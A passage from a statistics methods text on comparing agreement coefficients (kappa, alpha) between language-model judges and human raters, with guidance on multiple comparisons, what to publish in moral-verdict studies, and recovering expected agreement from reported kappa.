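To compare two models on kappa or alpha, the researcher calculates both coefficients on each bootstrap sample and takes an interval for the difference between them. Comparing the two separate intervals by eye isn't enough. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how consistently human examiners and language models marked Thai bar exam essays. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners (interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.77 among the models (0.54 to 0.91). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.76, excludes zero. It does so narrowly and is based on 15 sets of marks, so a replication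 would be stronger evidence than the interval.

Comparing more models raises the chance of a false finding. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. Among six real models tested on 1,497 general-knowledge questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 after it.

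### What to publish

A study that compares a model's moral verdicts with human ones should publish:

- the full table of counts for each model, before any merging, with refusals and ties included
- how the cases were chosen, and each side's verdict rates in the sample and, if known, in the population
- the model's recall for each verdict
- one chance-corrected coefficient, with its definition of expected agreement
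- a 95% interval, and whether it keeps runs and variants of a case together
- human agreement on the same cases, preferably with one annotator left out at a time
- the score of a constant verdict.

Vanbelle and colleagues advise reporting several coefficients, because each describes a different aspect of agreement. One coefficient is enough if the full table is available, since readers can calculate the others from it.

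Many papers give only raw agreement and kappa. As with the pooled ETHICS tasks, a reader can still recover the expected agreement as Pe = (Po − κ)/(1 − κ). For the coherence question this is (0.96 − 0.32)/0.68 = 0.94. If there are two verdicts and both raters give the common one at about the same rate, its share is roughly (1 + √(2Pe − 1))/2, here 97%, which is the average of the 99% and 95% in the published table. The method is less exact when kappa is close to 1, because small rounding errors have a large effect. An agreement of 94.9% with a kappa of 0.90 could mean an expected agreement anywhere from 0.46 to 0.51.

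With more than two verdicts, Pe still roughly indicates how balanced a sample was. On the 1,200 items that van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected, verdicts under different structured prompts matched 67.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. Pe was therefore 0.28, close to the 0.25 that four equally common verdicts would give. On the full set of dilemmas, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 63.4% to 77.3% and kappa from 0.322 to 0.621. If the pair with the lowest agreement also had the lowest kappa, and the pair with the highest agreement had the highest kappa, Pe was between 0.40 and 0.46. At a Pe of 0.43, 67.6% agreement would give a kappa of 0.43 instead of 0.55 (calculated here).
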